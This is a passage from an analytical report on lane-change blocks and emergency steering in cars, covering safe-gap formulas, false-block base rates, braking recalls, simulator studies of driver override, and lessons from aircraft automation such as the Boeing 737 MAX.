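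The UN Regulation 79 formula for lane changes that the car steers itself and the everyday two-second rule both give distances between these. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* describes the two-second rule as an intuitive way for people to keep a safe distance without calculating anything.

| Rule | Gap needed | What the gap allows for |
|---|---|---|
| Tsukuba trigger | 11 m | Two seconds at the present closing speed |
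| UN Regulation 79 | 30 m | Moderate braking by the car behind, which ends up one second back |
| Two-second rule | 56 m | Two seconds of travel by the car behind |
| RSS, with the values above | 93 m | An emergency stop by the car in front |

A block at 50 metres would therefore be correct by the RSS distance, but most drivers would consider it a false block because the faster car would still be 9 seconds away.

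### What the longer distance buys

The RSS distance has the advantage of a proof that the car behind will avoid a collision if it responds as the formula assumes. A collision from behind can happen only after the gap has fallen below the safe distance, and a car that responds this way from that moment has enough room to stop. The gap is then safe again or the car is stationary, and the same reasoning applies to the next dangerous moment. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a formally verified version of the argument. Anyone can check the distance with a calculator, unlike the safety values that a neural network estimates for a safety filter.

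The proof depends on its assumptions about braking and response times. The 93-metre distance falls to 45 metres if the car behind can also brake at 8 m/s², and rises to 109 metres if that car accelerates at 2 m/s² during the response time. Assuming that the car in front could stop instantly would raise the distance to 124 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this assumption because drivers would have to treat every moving car as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set the values. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) calls the choice of values a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness".

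Another option is to learn the values from traffic. The software in *SafeCast* (2025), which forecasts how other vehicles will move, infers braking and acceleration limits from their recent movements to be less overcautious. If a lane-change block worked this way, the same gap could be acceptable one day and not the next, so drivers would find it hard to learn when the car would refuse.

RSS also has a different purpose from a block. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car in the middle lane of a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from driving into it, so they aim only for cars that never cause a crash. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the formal side of the model, gives the example of a car that bears no responsibility when it is hit because another vehicle cut in recklessly. The distinction between causing a crash and being in one helps a manufacturer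 who is responsible for a driverless car, but a driver whose car has a block cares more about whether the crash happens.

### What the other driver will do

The Tsukuba trigger assumes both cars hold their speed, and RSS assumes the worst behaviour its limits allow. Real drivers react to each other. Suppose two cars are travelling at 80 km/h in adjacent lanes, one 12 metres behind the other, and the driver in front starts to move into the other car's lane. If the driver behind slows at 1 m/s² for 3 seconds, the gap grows to 16.5 metres. If that driver instead accelerates at 2 m/s² for 3 seconds to keep the other car out, the gap shrinks to 3 metres.

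These two cases look identical when the steering wheel turns. The RSS distance at these speeds is 53 metres, so a block that used it would stop both lane changes, while the Tsukuba trigger would let both begin. In the bad case, the gap would reach 5 metres after about 2.6 seconds, by which time the car could already be across the lane marking.

People routinely merge into gaps that RSS would rule out. *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions* (2023) cites measurements at three Dutch motorway sites, where drivers merging at under 60 km/h had mean headways of 12.6, 13.4 and 36.1 metres. These headways include the length of the car in front, so the actual gaps were several metres shorter. With the same braking and response values as before, RSS requires 34 metres of clear road at 60 km/h and 13 metres at 30 km/h. The average merge at two of the three sites would have broken the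 rule even at 30 km/h.

In congested traffic the gaps are smaller still. *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic* (2020) found that merging drivers end up with about 5 to 7 metres in front and behind, whether the neighbouring driver is courteous or rude. They adjust how they merge to reach that gap, including by moving sideways more slowly when the neighbour is rude. The gap at the start of a merge therefore doesn't reliably predict the gap at the end.

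A designer could avoid predicting other drivers by requiring a gap so large that nobody has to adjust. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this rule overcautious because a car that followed it would block traffic. In the 80 and 100 km/h case, no gap is large enough if both cars hold their speed, since the faster car eventually catches up.

Later papers try to loosen RSS for merging. *A Rule-Compliance Path Planner for Lane-Merge Scenarios Based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2024) argues that existing rules make cars drive too conservatively because they mainly consider extreme situations, and it defines a safe merge separately for drivers who cooperate and drivers who don't. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) takes the same approach and says that people cooperate through indicators and horns. Software has trouble interpreting these signals because some drivers make room when they see an indicator while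 others speed up to close the gap, and a horn can mean either "go ahead" or "stay out". A direct radio link between cars would remove the ambiguity, but only if both cars have one. *Parallel Autonomy* handles the same uncertainty with its collision-probability limit, which makes the car refuse more gaps.

### When the driver is right to do what looks unsafe

Even a perfect forecast of the next lane would not be enough, because the danger in the driver's own lane is sometimes worse, as with Inagaki's tanker. RSS requires a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another one, and Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* adds that this holds even if the car has to break the rules about lane lines.

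Suppose a ladder falls off a van 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 80 km/h. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 31 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before the driver reacts, so it will hit the ladder if it stays in its lane. In the next lane, a car doing 90 km/h is 20 metres behind. It would take 7 seconds to close that gap, so its driver can avoid a collision by braking lightly. The first driver should therefore swerve, but the RSS distance for these speeds is 72 metres, and a system that enforced only that distance would block the swerve.

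The rule about avoiding a crash would permit the swerve if the car's sensors had detected the ladder. One scenario in the Tsukuba trials reproduces this problem. The driver starts to pass a slow vehicle, and the system intervenes because of a motorbike in the blind spot. Then the slow vehicle suddenly stops, which the driver can see but the system cannot detect. Braking alone is almost never enough, so the driver has to steer.

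Drivers can have good reason to do something that looks unsafe in several other situations:

- An ambulance comes up behind a queue, and drivers squeeze towards the next lane to make a path. Vehicles there are often within 5 metres, so a trigger based on distance would act at walking pace.
- A vehicle on the other side drifts towards the car, and the only free space is a gap that is smaller than the rule allows.
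- A vehicle behind is about to hit the car and won't be able to stop.
- Roadworks, snow or a police officer's directions move traffic away from the painted lanes.
- A slip road is about to end. The driver can take a tight gap now or stop and merge from a standstill.

Blocking a risky merge from a slip road can lead to a riskier one. By the RSS formula, a car that joins at 80 km/h in front of one doing 100 km/h needs a gap of 93 metres. A car that has stopped needs 124 metres, and more again to allow for accelerating. A system that judges each lane change separately will not account for the risk created by refusing one.

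Designers can write exceptions for some of these cases. Turning the block off below 20 km/h would solve the ambulance problem with little loss of safety, since few people die in sideswipes at that speed. Exceptions for debris and sudden stops are harder to write, because drivers face them at the speeds where the block is most useful.

### Rare dangers and frequent mistakes

Dangerous lane changes are rare, so a system that judges nearly every lane change correctly can still be wrong most of the times it blocks one. Suppose 1 lane change in 10,000 is dangerous, and the system blocks 95% of the dangerous ones and 0.1% of the safe ones. Over 10,000 lane changes, it would make about 10 false blocks and about 1 correct one.

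The share of blocks that are correct is

p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of lane changes that are dangerous, d is the detection rate and f is the false-block rate. With the numbers above, it is about 9%. Better detection hardly helps, because even a perfect d would raise it only to 9.1%. A lower false-block rate does much more.

| Detection rate | False-block rate | Correct blocks per 10,000 lane changes | False blocks per 10,000 |
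|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 0.95 | 10 |
| 80% | 0.01% | 0.8 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.0001% | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The earlier example about driver override assumed that 1 intervention in 100 was a false block. If 1 lane change in 10,000 is dangerous, the system could wrongly block only about one safe lane change in a million to reach that rate, as in the last row.

Ten false blocks for each true one might still be acceptable. A driver who changes lanes 20 times a day would experience a false block about every 50 days. If the driver feels only brief resistance in the wheel during an ordinary lane change, that is a minor inconvenience compared with a crash. A false block is much worse if the driver needs the lane and cannot overpower the system.

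A car is probably more likely to wrongly block an emergency swerve than an ordinary lane change, because swerves are sudden and often go into small gaps. Suppose 1 lane change in 10,000 is a necessary swerve and a hard block stops half of them. For every 10,000 lane changes, the block would then prevent at most 0.95 crashes and cause 0.5. Those blocked swerves would add only about 0.005 percentage points to the overall false-block rate, so designers of a hard block also need to know the rate in emergencies.

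False blocks are also likely to happen repeatedly in the same places. Truck drivers told American regulators that automatic braking had reacted to the shadow of an overpass and to guardrails on a bend, according to *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line. If a lane-change block had a similar fault, most drivers would never notice it, but someone who passed the same guardrail every morning might stop trusting the system.

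### Wrong interventions on the road

Nearly all the public evidence on wrong interventions concerns braking. In May 2026, Hyundai recalled more than 421,000 vehicles in the United States because software in the front camera could make them brake too early. According to Fox Business' *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking* (2026), the company had received 376 reports in 18 months, including four crashes in which a following vehicle hit the Hyundai and four alleged injuries. That is about one report per 1,100 vehicles.

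In January 2025, NHTSA stepped up an investigation of 295,125 Hondas after reviewing 475 reports of unneeded braking, three of them involving crashes. TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem* (2025) notes that Honda's dealers could not reproduce the fault and told owners that the braking was normal. Honda suggested that some customers did not understand the system's limits. That may be true, but when a driver says the road was clear, it is hard to tell whether the car was wrong to brake without a recording of what its sensors detected.

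The Tesla investigation that NHTSA closed in July 2026 covered a different fault, in which cars slowed unexpectedly while cruise control or Tesla's self-driving software was on. Automatic emergency braking was not involved, according to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026). Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency cited a low demonstrated hazard. Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) reports that complaints fell from about 300 at the start to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. This decline shows that software updates can fix false braking, but it is weak evidence about systems that intervene in manual driving.

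The same article shows why complaints are an unreliable measure. They rose after Tesla stopped using radar in 2021, which suggests a technical cause, but they also rose after news of a recall, which suggests publicity makes people report problems they would otherwise have ignored. A car that wrongly resists a lane change for half a second would probably produce very few complaints.

The fault closest to a false lane-change block led Paccar to recall more than 6,000 Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks in November 2026. Their software could register the radar as further left than it was. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* explains that the trucks could then treat slow or stationary objects in the left lane as vehicles ahead and brake for them. Paccar estimates that 0.1% of the recalled trucks have the fault, and it knows of no injuries. In a car with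 a lane-change block, the same error could make an empty lane look occupied, or the reverse.

In 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation of Freightliner and Western Star trucks that involved more serious harm. Among the reports of false braking, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. Land Line also cites research by Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, who found that driverless cars sometimes brake abruptly for no reason. A guardian system may share their software.

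Regulation is being delayed because cars still miss hazards. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers to meet its automatic emergency braking standard from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says that in preliminary tests, 2025 model-year cars did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The agency also asked for data on false braking and the danger of unexpected braking.

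Preventing more high-speed crashes makes false braking harder to avoid. The standard requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and to detect pedestrians in the dark, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. To stop from 100 km/h at 9 m/s², a car must start braking about 1.5 seconds before it would reach a stationary vehicle, roughly 0.6 seconds before the driver's last chance to swerve. During those 0.6 seconds, the car has to brake without knowing whether the driver is about to steer. The carmakers' association argues that the unchanged standard would make cars behave erratically, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The association is suing to block the standard, so it has a reason to exaggerate, but the physics lends its argument some support.

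There is far less evidence about steering. In 2026, Ford repeated a recall of more than 1,000 Lincoln Nautilus cars whose lane centring did not detect that drivers had taken their hands off the wheel, according to *Lincoln Nautilus Lane Center Assist Recall Issued Again* (2026). That fault was in monitoring the driver, not in steering the car. The shortage of steering recalls could mean that wrong steering interventions are rare, or that drivers overpower them with one hand and forget about them.

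### How testers could measure false blocks

Test programmes have concentrated on whether a system acts when it should. Jacob (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*, notes that the American standard also includes tests intended to limit false activations. NHTSA had planned to add blind-spot intervention and lane keeping to its five-star safety rating, but has delayed this until 2027, according to Jalopnik's *Feds Back Off On Pretending To Care About Pedestrian Safety*. Until then, American buyers cannot use the rating to compare how well cars block lane changes.

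A track test can check a situation known to cause false blocks, such as a metal plate in the road or a row of parked cars on a bend, but it cannot show that false blocks are rare. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out, in discussing crashes, that an event with a small probability p has a substantial chance of not occurring in 1/p trials. A system that wrongly blocks one safe lane change in a million has about a 37% chance of getting through a million of them without a false block. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in a million, testers would need about 3 million safe lane changes with no false block, and they would have to start again after every change to the software.

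For fatal crashes, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the equivalent figure at about 30 billion miles, which they consider impractical. The number of lane changes needed is manageable, since 150,000 cars making 20 a day each would make 3 million in one day. A manufacturer could run the block in customers' cars without letting it touch the steering, and record when it would have intervened. If the driver then changed lanes without trouble, the block would usually have been a false one.

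Some of these records would be misleading, since a lane change can end without a collision only because the driver behind braked hard. Testers could look for that braking in the sensor data, but they would have to decide how much braking by another driver makes a lane change unsafe. The 11-metre and 93-metre rules differ on that same point.

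## What happens when driver and car disagree

A car can correctly detect that a gap is unsafe while the driver keeps steering into it. Researchers study these conflicts mostly in simulators, where a mistake can't hurt anyone, and occasionally on test tracks. They compare what happens when the driver overrides the car and when the car overrides the driver.

### Pushing through a block

The closest test of a lane-change block is the first of three simulator studies at the University of Tsukuba. Alzamili had 48 people drive at 80 km/h and come up behind vehicles doing 70 km/h, which gave them a reason to change lanes. Half had a soft block, which sounded an alert and raised the friction in the steering wheel from 1 to 9.6 newton-metres when it detected an unsafe lane change. The other half had a hard block, which used steer-by-wire to hold the car in the middle of its lane however they turned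 the wheel. They could still brake and accelerate.

Each driver faced four emergencies. In two, the danger was a vehicle in the blind spot, which the system could detect. The other two went beyond the system's design limits. In one, a car came from behind at 100 km/h and the system did not detect it. The other was the motorbike scenario described earlier, in which the vehicle ahead suddenly stopped.

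| Hazard | Crash | Soft block | Hard block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within design limits | Side | 6 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Within design limits | Rear-end | 1 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Outside design limits | Side | 23 of 48 | 20 of 48 |
| Outside design limits | Rear-end | 9 of 48 | 20 of 48 |

The hard block prevented every side collision with a vehicle it could detect. The soft block let six happen, although it resisted about as strongly as UN Regulation 79 permits. Outside the design limits, drivers with the hard block hit the vehicle ahead more than twice as often as drivers with the soft block, because their steering had no effect and they could not swerve. Only half of those 48 emergencies involved the sudden stop. If all the rear-end crashes happened in that half, drivers crashed in 20 of 24 sudden stops with the hard block and 9 of 24 with the soft block.

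Nearly half of these emergencies ended in a side crash, whichever system the car had. Alzamili attributes this to drivers overestimating what the system could do. That is plausible, since they did not know it would miss the fast car. But the study had no group driving without help, so it cannot show whether they would have done better alone.

The hard block led to 4 fewer crashes per 48 emergencies than the soft block within the design limits, and 8 more outside them. At those rates, it leads to fewer crashes overall as long as fewer than a third of emergencies involve something the car cannot detect. That threshold is rough and could easily be a quarter or a half, because the counts are small and a researcher chose the emergencies.

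Drivers with the soft block also braked sooner. In the emergencies outside the design limits, drivers with the hard block turned the wheel further, though it no longer steered the car. Alzamili suggests that the automatic steering distracted them. With soft resistance, a driver can feel that something is wrong without any change in how the wheel steers the car.

### Switching between soft and hard

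The adaptive system in the second Tsukuba study could either stiffen the wheel or disconnect the steering, depending on how well the driver could see the danger. If part of the other vehicle was visible through the side window or in the mirror, the system stiffened the wheel to 5 or 7 newton-metres. If a car was approaching fast from behind, the resistance was 9.6 newton-metres. The system disconnected the steering only when the other vehicle was in the blind spot, where the driver could not see it on the simulator's screens.

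Muslim and Itoh, in *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, report results for 40 drivers in four groups of ten. Each driver attempted four dangerous lane changes, for a total of 40 per group. Drivers without help crashed 27 times, those with the soft block 10 times, and those with the adaptive system 5 times. Those with the hard block did not crash.

The hard block was therefore safer, but drivers rated their trust in the adaptive system significantly higher. The case for switching depends on the first study, in which a hard block caused crashes when the car had missed something. The second study did not test for this failure, because the systems could detect every hazard in it. No group drove the adaptive system beyond its limits.

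The adaptive system might not have done well in the sudden-stop emergency, because the motorbike was in the blind spot, where that system disconnects the steering. It would have trapped the driver just as the hard block did. A driver's poor view of the neighbouring vehicle is a good reason to distrust their steering, but it doesn't show whether the lane ahead is clear. A better rule would disconnect the steering only when the car also has good evidence that its own lane is clear. This rule would still fail if the sensors missed the stopped vehicle, but the car would at least check where a swerving driver is most likely to be looking.

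The third study used the same adaptive system with different drivers. Forty-two people took part once a week for four weeks, and together they made 168 dangerous overtaking attempts each week. The researchers counted a crash whenever the time to collision fell below one second.

| Week | Preparation | Crashes in 168 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No system | 77 |
| 2 | Two pages of written instructions | 26 |
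| 3 | Half an hour on an illustrated owner's manual | 8 |
| 4 | Half an hour of practical training | 0 |

Near misses, with a time to collision between one and two seconds, also became rarer but never disappeared. The improvement is large, but some of it must come from practice, because the same people met the same kinds of hazard every week and no comparison group repeated the drives without training. Week 2 is closest to what a car buyer gets, and many buyers would not read the two pages. A hard block can stop a lane change without driver training, an advantage that the trust ratings do not capture.

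### When the car swerves

When a car swerves out of its lane to avoid a collision, rather than blocking a lane change, drivers who feel the wheel turn by itself tend to hold on to it. Hesse, Schieben and colleagues report three studies of this at the German Aerospace Center in *Interaction design for automation initiated steering manoeuvres for collision avoidance*.

In one experiment, 40 people drove a simulator at 100 km/h and an obstacle appeared 2.1 seconds ahead, too close for braking to help. All ten drivers without assistance hit it. When the car steered with a torque of up to 9.9 newton-metres, between 3 and 5 drivers out of 10 got past, depending on the warning. The others gripped the wheel or steered back. Later in the same experiment, the car swerved towards oncoming traffic for no reason. Six drivers out of ten kept it roughly in lane if two tugs on the wheel had shown them the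 direction beforehand, compared with one in ten after a beep.

The second study used a real car, a Volkswagen Passat with steer-by-wire, on a test track in Brunswick. Its 45 drivers believed they were testing the steering system. While they were driving at 50 km/h, an obstacle slid out across half the lane, and the car began to steer 1.6 seconds before it would have hit the obstacle. For one group, the steering wheel stayed connected. For another, turning the wheel had no effect for the first half second. During the next 0.3 seconds, drivers got control back if they steered against the car, and after that they all got it back.

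When the car swerved to avoid an obstacle, all 15 drivers with a connected steering wheel still hit it because their grip on the wheel counteracted the swerve. All 15 drivers without assistance also hit it, but 14 of the 15 with a disconnected wheel missed it. The car then swerved for no reason at 30 km/h. Every driver with a connected wheel stopped this swerve within 0.85 metres, again by gripping the wheel, and no driver with a disconnected wheel did. The cars with disconnected wheels went an average of 1.82 metres off course.

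In the third study, again in a simulator, researchers tried to distinguish justified swerves from false alarms by how far the driver turned the wheel. Drivers in the track study had steered back by less than 22 degrees when the swerve was justified and by more when it was not. The researchers therefore let drivers reconnect the wheel by steering more than 22 degrees against the car. This worked well when the swerve was justified, and 37 of 42 drivers avoided the obstacle. In the false alarm, every driver reconnected the wheel, but only after about 0.7 seconds, and none kept the car within the 0.85-metre limit. At 100 km/h, even a driver who reacts in half a second is already more than 0.85 metres off course.

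The 22-degree rule, a version of the override rules discussed earlier, failed because there was no time left to act on the drivers' intention, even though it could be detected. The car drifted less far than in a real emergency, which shows that drivers recognised the false alarm and cut it short.

Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020) measured the same trade-off with three settings in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*. In the study, which the Toyota Research Institute helped fund, 48 people drove a simulator at 60 km/h. Pedestrians, deer or vehicles came into the lane from the right and stopped about one second ahead, and the car steered around them to the left. Sixteen drivers had a light wheel they could easily overpower, 16 had a wheel about three times as stiff, and 16 had a wheel that moved but did not steer the car.

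For each driver, the car swerved correctly eight times and then failed once. It either did nothing about an obstacle or steered into oncoming traffic when there was no obstacle to avoid.

| Steering wheel | Crashes when the car swerved correctly | Crashes when it did nothing | Crashes when it swerved needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 29 of 128 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Stiff | 6 of 128 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
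| Disconnected | 0 of 128 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The numbers in the middle column are too small to be conclusive, but they are consistent with what drivers told the researchers. Drivers with a disconnected wheel had come to rely on the car, and reacted late or not at all when it failed to act. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that the automation would always help, much as an advertisement might.

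The stiff wheel was a poor compromise. Drivers said they recognised the needless swerve but could not overpower it in time, so they felt they had an override but could make little use of it. The law might treat the stiff wheel as a soft intervention, but for a panicked driver with a second to react, it was nearly a hard one.

If every crash counts equally, the disconnected wheel is better than the light one until about 27% of the car's swerves are needless. A carmaker should be able to keep the share below that, although the rarity of real danger makes this harder. But few people would count the crashes equally, because a driver whose car steers into a lorry on an otherwise empty road has a claim against the manufacturer, while one who hits a deer after the car fails to help has had an accident.

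These experiments also exaggerate the danger of a hard lane-change block. A mistaken block usually leaves the car in its lane and annoys the driver, while a mistaken swerve puts the car in someone else's lane. A block is comparably dangerous in a case like the Tsukuba emergency with the sudden stop, which requires two hazards at once.

Drivers in the other lane have no override. In *Automatic evasion seen from the opposing traffic*, Rüger, Nitsch and Färber had 48 people drive a real car on an empty test field while wearing headsets that showed a virtual street. At 50 km/h, an oncoming car swerved 0.75 or 1.25 metres into their lane to avoid a braking car or a child, or because it had mistaken some waste bins for an obstacle. When drivers had two seconds before reaching the swerving car, they avoided it in all 72 encounters. With one second, they hit it in 22 of 72, and 17 of those collisions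 were in the scene with the child, where drivers also reacted more slowly. A system that swerves only when oncoming traffic is at least two seconds away would give other drivers time to correct for its mistakes, but it would also have to let some crashes happen.

### Hazards the driver has not seen

The drivers in Brunswick could see the obstacle, but a guardian system also has to work when the driver can't see the hazard and doesn't know why the wheel is moving, as is normal when it is in a blind spot.

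*Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) tested three ways for drivers and software to share control. Eleven people drove a simple simulator at 36 km/h along a track with ten obstacles. The researchers hid two of the obstacles from the drivers and another two from the software. In one arrangement, drivers switched the automation on and off with a button. In another, they and the software steered together all the time, through a wheel the driver could easily overpower. The third worked like a guardian system, in which the person drove and the software took the wheel only when it predicted a crash.

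The guardian arrangement did worst with the invisible obstacles, hitting 19 of 66, compared with 3 when driver and software steered together and 4 with the button. It did best with obstacles the software had missed, hitting none of 66, because the driver was already driving and alert.

This is a problem for guardian systems, which exist to handle hazards the driver hasn't seen. The motor was strong enough for the software to overpower the driver, so the likely causes are the suddenness of the takeover and the driver's resistance to it. When cars avoided an invisible obstacle, those with the guardian system left the middle of the road an average of 9 metres before it, compared with 12 metres for those with shared steering, a difference of 0.3 seconds at 36 km/h. Drivers with shared steering may have yielded sooner because they had felt the software steering all along.

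The study tested eleven people, ten of them men, on a crude simulator, and the drivers knew there were invisible obstacles. Still, the result supports designing cars to steer gently and early rather than take over the wheel late.

People seem to fight the car less when it was already driving. In *Human Factors of Driving Automation*, 36 people rode on a test track in a car that they believed was driving itself. When it braked or steered to avoid a box in the lane, they looked towards the box and did not intervene. The manoeuvres were moderate, so the test is only loosely comparable to an emergency at 100 km/h. A driver who is steering has a plan of their own, unlike someone who has handed over the driving. A lane-change block always acts on a driver who is steering, so studies of self-driving cars will tend to underestimate the resistance.

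### Whether drivers will accept it

Few drivers have had a car override them, so surveys asking whether they would accept it mostly collect guesses. For *Designing a Guardian Angel* (2018), Maurer, Erbach and colleagues first let 24 people from the engineering company Bosch and a nearby university experience it in a simulator built from a BMW. At one junction, a police car sped across their path as they pulled out, and their car braked and steered left to avoid it. On a different route, the car overrode them for convenience. It got them to look at their phones, so that they missed a sign, and then braked hard and turned left for them.

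After the near miss, 23 of the 24 participants said they would want such a system in their own car. Opinion on the forced turn was mixed. One participant who often gets lost liked it, and another said it felt like an emergency. This is similar to the distinction in the liberty argument between stopping a crash and deciding where somebody goes.

The same people were far more cautious in a questionnaire. When asked in general terms about giving a car control in critical situations, only 8 said they would do it, 10 said it depended, and 6 wanted to drive without automation. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because in the simulator the car had just been right in a situation the participants had seen for themselves, while in the questionnaire they had to imagine a car that might be wrong. When asked how they would react if the system made a mistake, 14 said they would stop using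 it and 2 said they would carry on. Nobody in the study experienced a mistake, and almost all of the participants described themselves as keen on technology, so the figure of 23 is probably an upper limit.

Alzamili did expose drivers to the system's limits, and their acceptance of both blocks fell, though less for the soft one. Drivers preferred the hard block within the design limits and the soft block outside them, a sensible response to the crashes they had. Customers could therefore be happy with a hard block during a carmaker's test drives, then turn against it the first time it traps them.

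The largest study of how these interventions feel is the racing experiment by Oh and colleagues, with 83 drivers. Twenty-nine had the gradual filter, 29 had the last-resort filter, and 25 had no help. The researchers told all the drivers that they might get help. Each person drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes under their group's condition, and five more minutes without help.

The gradual filter was active for 30.3% of the assisted session and the last-resort filter for 19.7%, but the average change to the driver's commands was much smaller with the gradual filter (0.184 versus 0.305 in the study's units). Drivers noticed the size of the corrections more than their number. Those with the gradual filter were the most satisfied, and they felt significantly more in control than those with the last-resort filter and about as much in control as drivers with no filter. Both filters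 used the same estimate of danger, and the difference in crashes was not statistically significant.

A car can interfere with a driver's commands almost a third of the time without making the driver feel overruled. That is encouraging for designers but slightly worrying for anyone who wants drivers to know what their car is doing. In this case, arrows on the screen showed drivers the direction and size of each correction.

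The simulator did not move, and racing is a special case because people driving a racing car to its limit expect to be near the edge of the safe set much of the time. On a motorway the filter would rarely intervene, so drivers would have little chance to get used to it, and an abrupt last-resort filter might startle them more than it did the racers.

In the final unassisted session, Oh and colleagues saw a possible sign of over-reliance. People who had driven without help kept getting faster. Both groups that had used a filter were fastest with it and slowed down once it was removed, finishing slightly behind the people who had practised alone. None of the differences in lap time was significant, and twenty minutes is a short time in which to lose a skill or fail to learn one. One of the Bosch participants had a similar worry, expecting to lose driving skills by relying on the forced turn.

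More recent experiments try to measure separately the feelings that these studies tend to combine. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares driving manually, steering together with an automated system, and trading control back and forth with it, and records separately whether people felt in control, responsible, safe and trusting. This is useful because a driver whose car has a hard block could reasonably feel safe but not at all responsible.

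### Getting control back

Ending an intervention can also be difficult, as the videos from the Bosch simulator show. While the car was avoiding the police car, most participants kept their foot on the accelerator. Some took it off when a voice explained that the car had stepped in to prevent an accident, but several of those then waited, unsure whether they were allowed to go. One asked, "may I now drive again?" During the forced turn, which participants did not understand, they steered, braked and accelerated against the car.

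Returning control of the accelerator is the dangerous part. If the car had returned all the controls as soon as the danger passed, it would have sped up because the driver's foot had never moved off the pedal. The remedy proposed for the Paris crash would help here too, by keeping the power low until the driver has lifted off the pedal and pressed it again.

A spoken explanation helped people understand, and all but one participant also wanted a warning beforehand. But saying a sentence takes about as long as the whole emergency, so the car can only explain afterwards. During the intervention, it has to rely on something quicker, such as the tug on the wheel that worked best in the German study.

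Researchers have returned control to the driver in several ways. At Tsukuba, one tone signaled that the danger had passed, and another sounded three seconds later, when the driver regained control of the steering. In the Michigan simulator, the car kept steering until the driver pressed a red button. Bhardwaj and colleagues had expected drivers with a disconnected wheel to take longer to press it because they would have lost touch with the car, but found no significant difference between the groups.

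The button makes it clear who is driving, but the hard intervention lasts until the driver remembers to press it, and a driver who has just been frightened may not. With the tones, the driver doesn't have to do anything, but the car returns control while moving to someone who may not be ready. The tones seem enough after a lane-change block, which leaves the car going straight in its own lane. After a swerve, there is a stronger case for waiting until the driver presses the button.

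*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) studied how people steer in the first moments after taking over from automation. 41 people sat in a real car connected to a simulator while sensors on the wheel and pedals recorded what they did. All of them were between 20 and 35, as were nearly all the drivers at Michigan. The results may therefore overestimate how well older drivers would do, since they react more slowly and have less strength to overpower a stiff wheel.

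### What aircraft can teach

Aircraft makers had these arguments decades before carmakers did, and settled them in different ways. Maurer and colleagues give Airbus aircraft as an example of "hard automation", which can overrule the person in charge. In normal operation, the computers in an Airbus A320 prevent the aircraft from stalling even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, and they prevent it from banking beyond 67 degrees. Boeing chose a soft intervention for the 777. If the pilot banks too steeply, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can still bank further by pushing harder.

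Both kinds of aircraft have excellent safety records, so the comparison does not show which is better, but a Lufthansa flight in November 2014 shows how a hard limit can fail. Two of the three sensors that measure the A321's angle to the airflow froze in flight. The computers rejected the working sensor's reading because it disagreed with the other two, calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall, and pushed the nose down against the pilot's stick. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The crew held it level, consulted the airline's engineers from the air, and switched off one of the computers that supplied the false data, which removed the limit. They landed safely because they had enough height, time and expert help to deal with the fault.

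The F-16 fighter has the closest thing to a guardian system in regular service. The system, carried by American F-16s since 2014, compares the aircraft's path with a digital map of the ground. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has done nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up hard. The pilot can cancel the maneuver with a switch on the stick. The system has saved more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness in a tight turn.

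The system's designers ranked avoiding a crash last, after doing no harm and staying out of the way of a pilot who was flying low on purpose. It therefore acts so late that an alert pilot would already have pulled up. The racing drivers disliked this type of last-resort filter. The pilots' experience differs because their system hardly ever acts unless something has gone badly wrong, whereas the racers' filter acted for a fifth of the session.

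The Boeing 737 MAX shows the opposite danger, that the automation may be wrong. Its software, MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor suggested that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. It used one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. False readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total. Oh and colleagues cite research on the MAX when they warn of "automation surprise", in which people cannot tell what the machine is doing or why.

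In theory, the pilots could override MCAS by reversing it with switches on the control column or stopping it with two switches on the centre console. But it could start again five seconds after each reversal, and in the first crash the captain countered it more than 20 times. Pulling back on the column interrupted similar automatic movements on earlier 737s but did not stop MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual. In the second crash, the crew used the console switches, but by then the aircraft was going too fast for them to reverse MCAS's movements by hand.

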